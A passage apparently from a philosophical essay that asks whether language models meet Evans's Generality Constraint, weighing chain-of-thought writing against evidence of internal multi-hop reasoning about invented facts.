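A defender of Evans can count these successes in the model's favour, since the constraint sets no time limit on forming a new thought and people also use pencil and paper. An opponent can reply that the model is using the written word in place of a concept. If a model can get from Hay as the answer to one question to Hay as the subject of another only by writing the name down and reading it again, then only a word on the page connects its two representations of Hay. The experiments with invented facts about real things count against the strongest form of this reply, because a model that answers correctly without writing the linking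 word must have made the connection internally. But it did so only some of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model can make the connection depends on which facts its training happened to combine.
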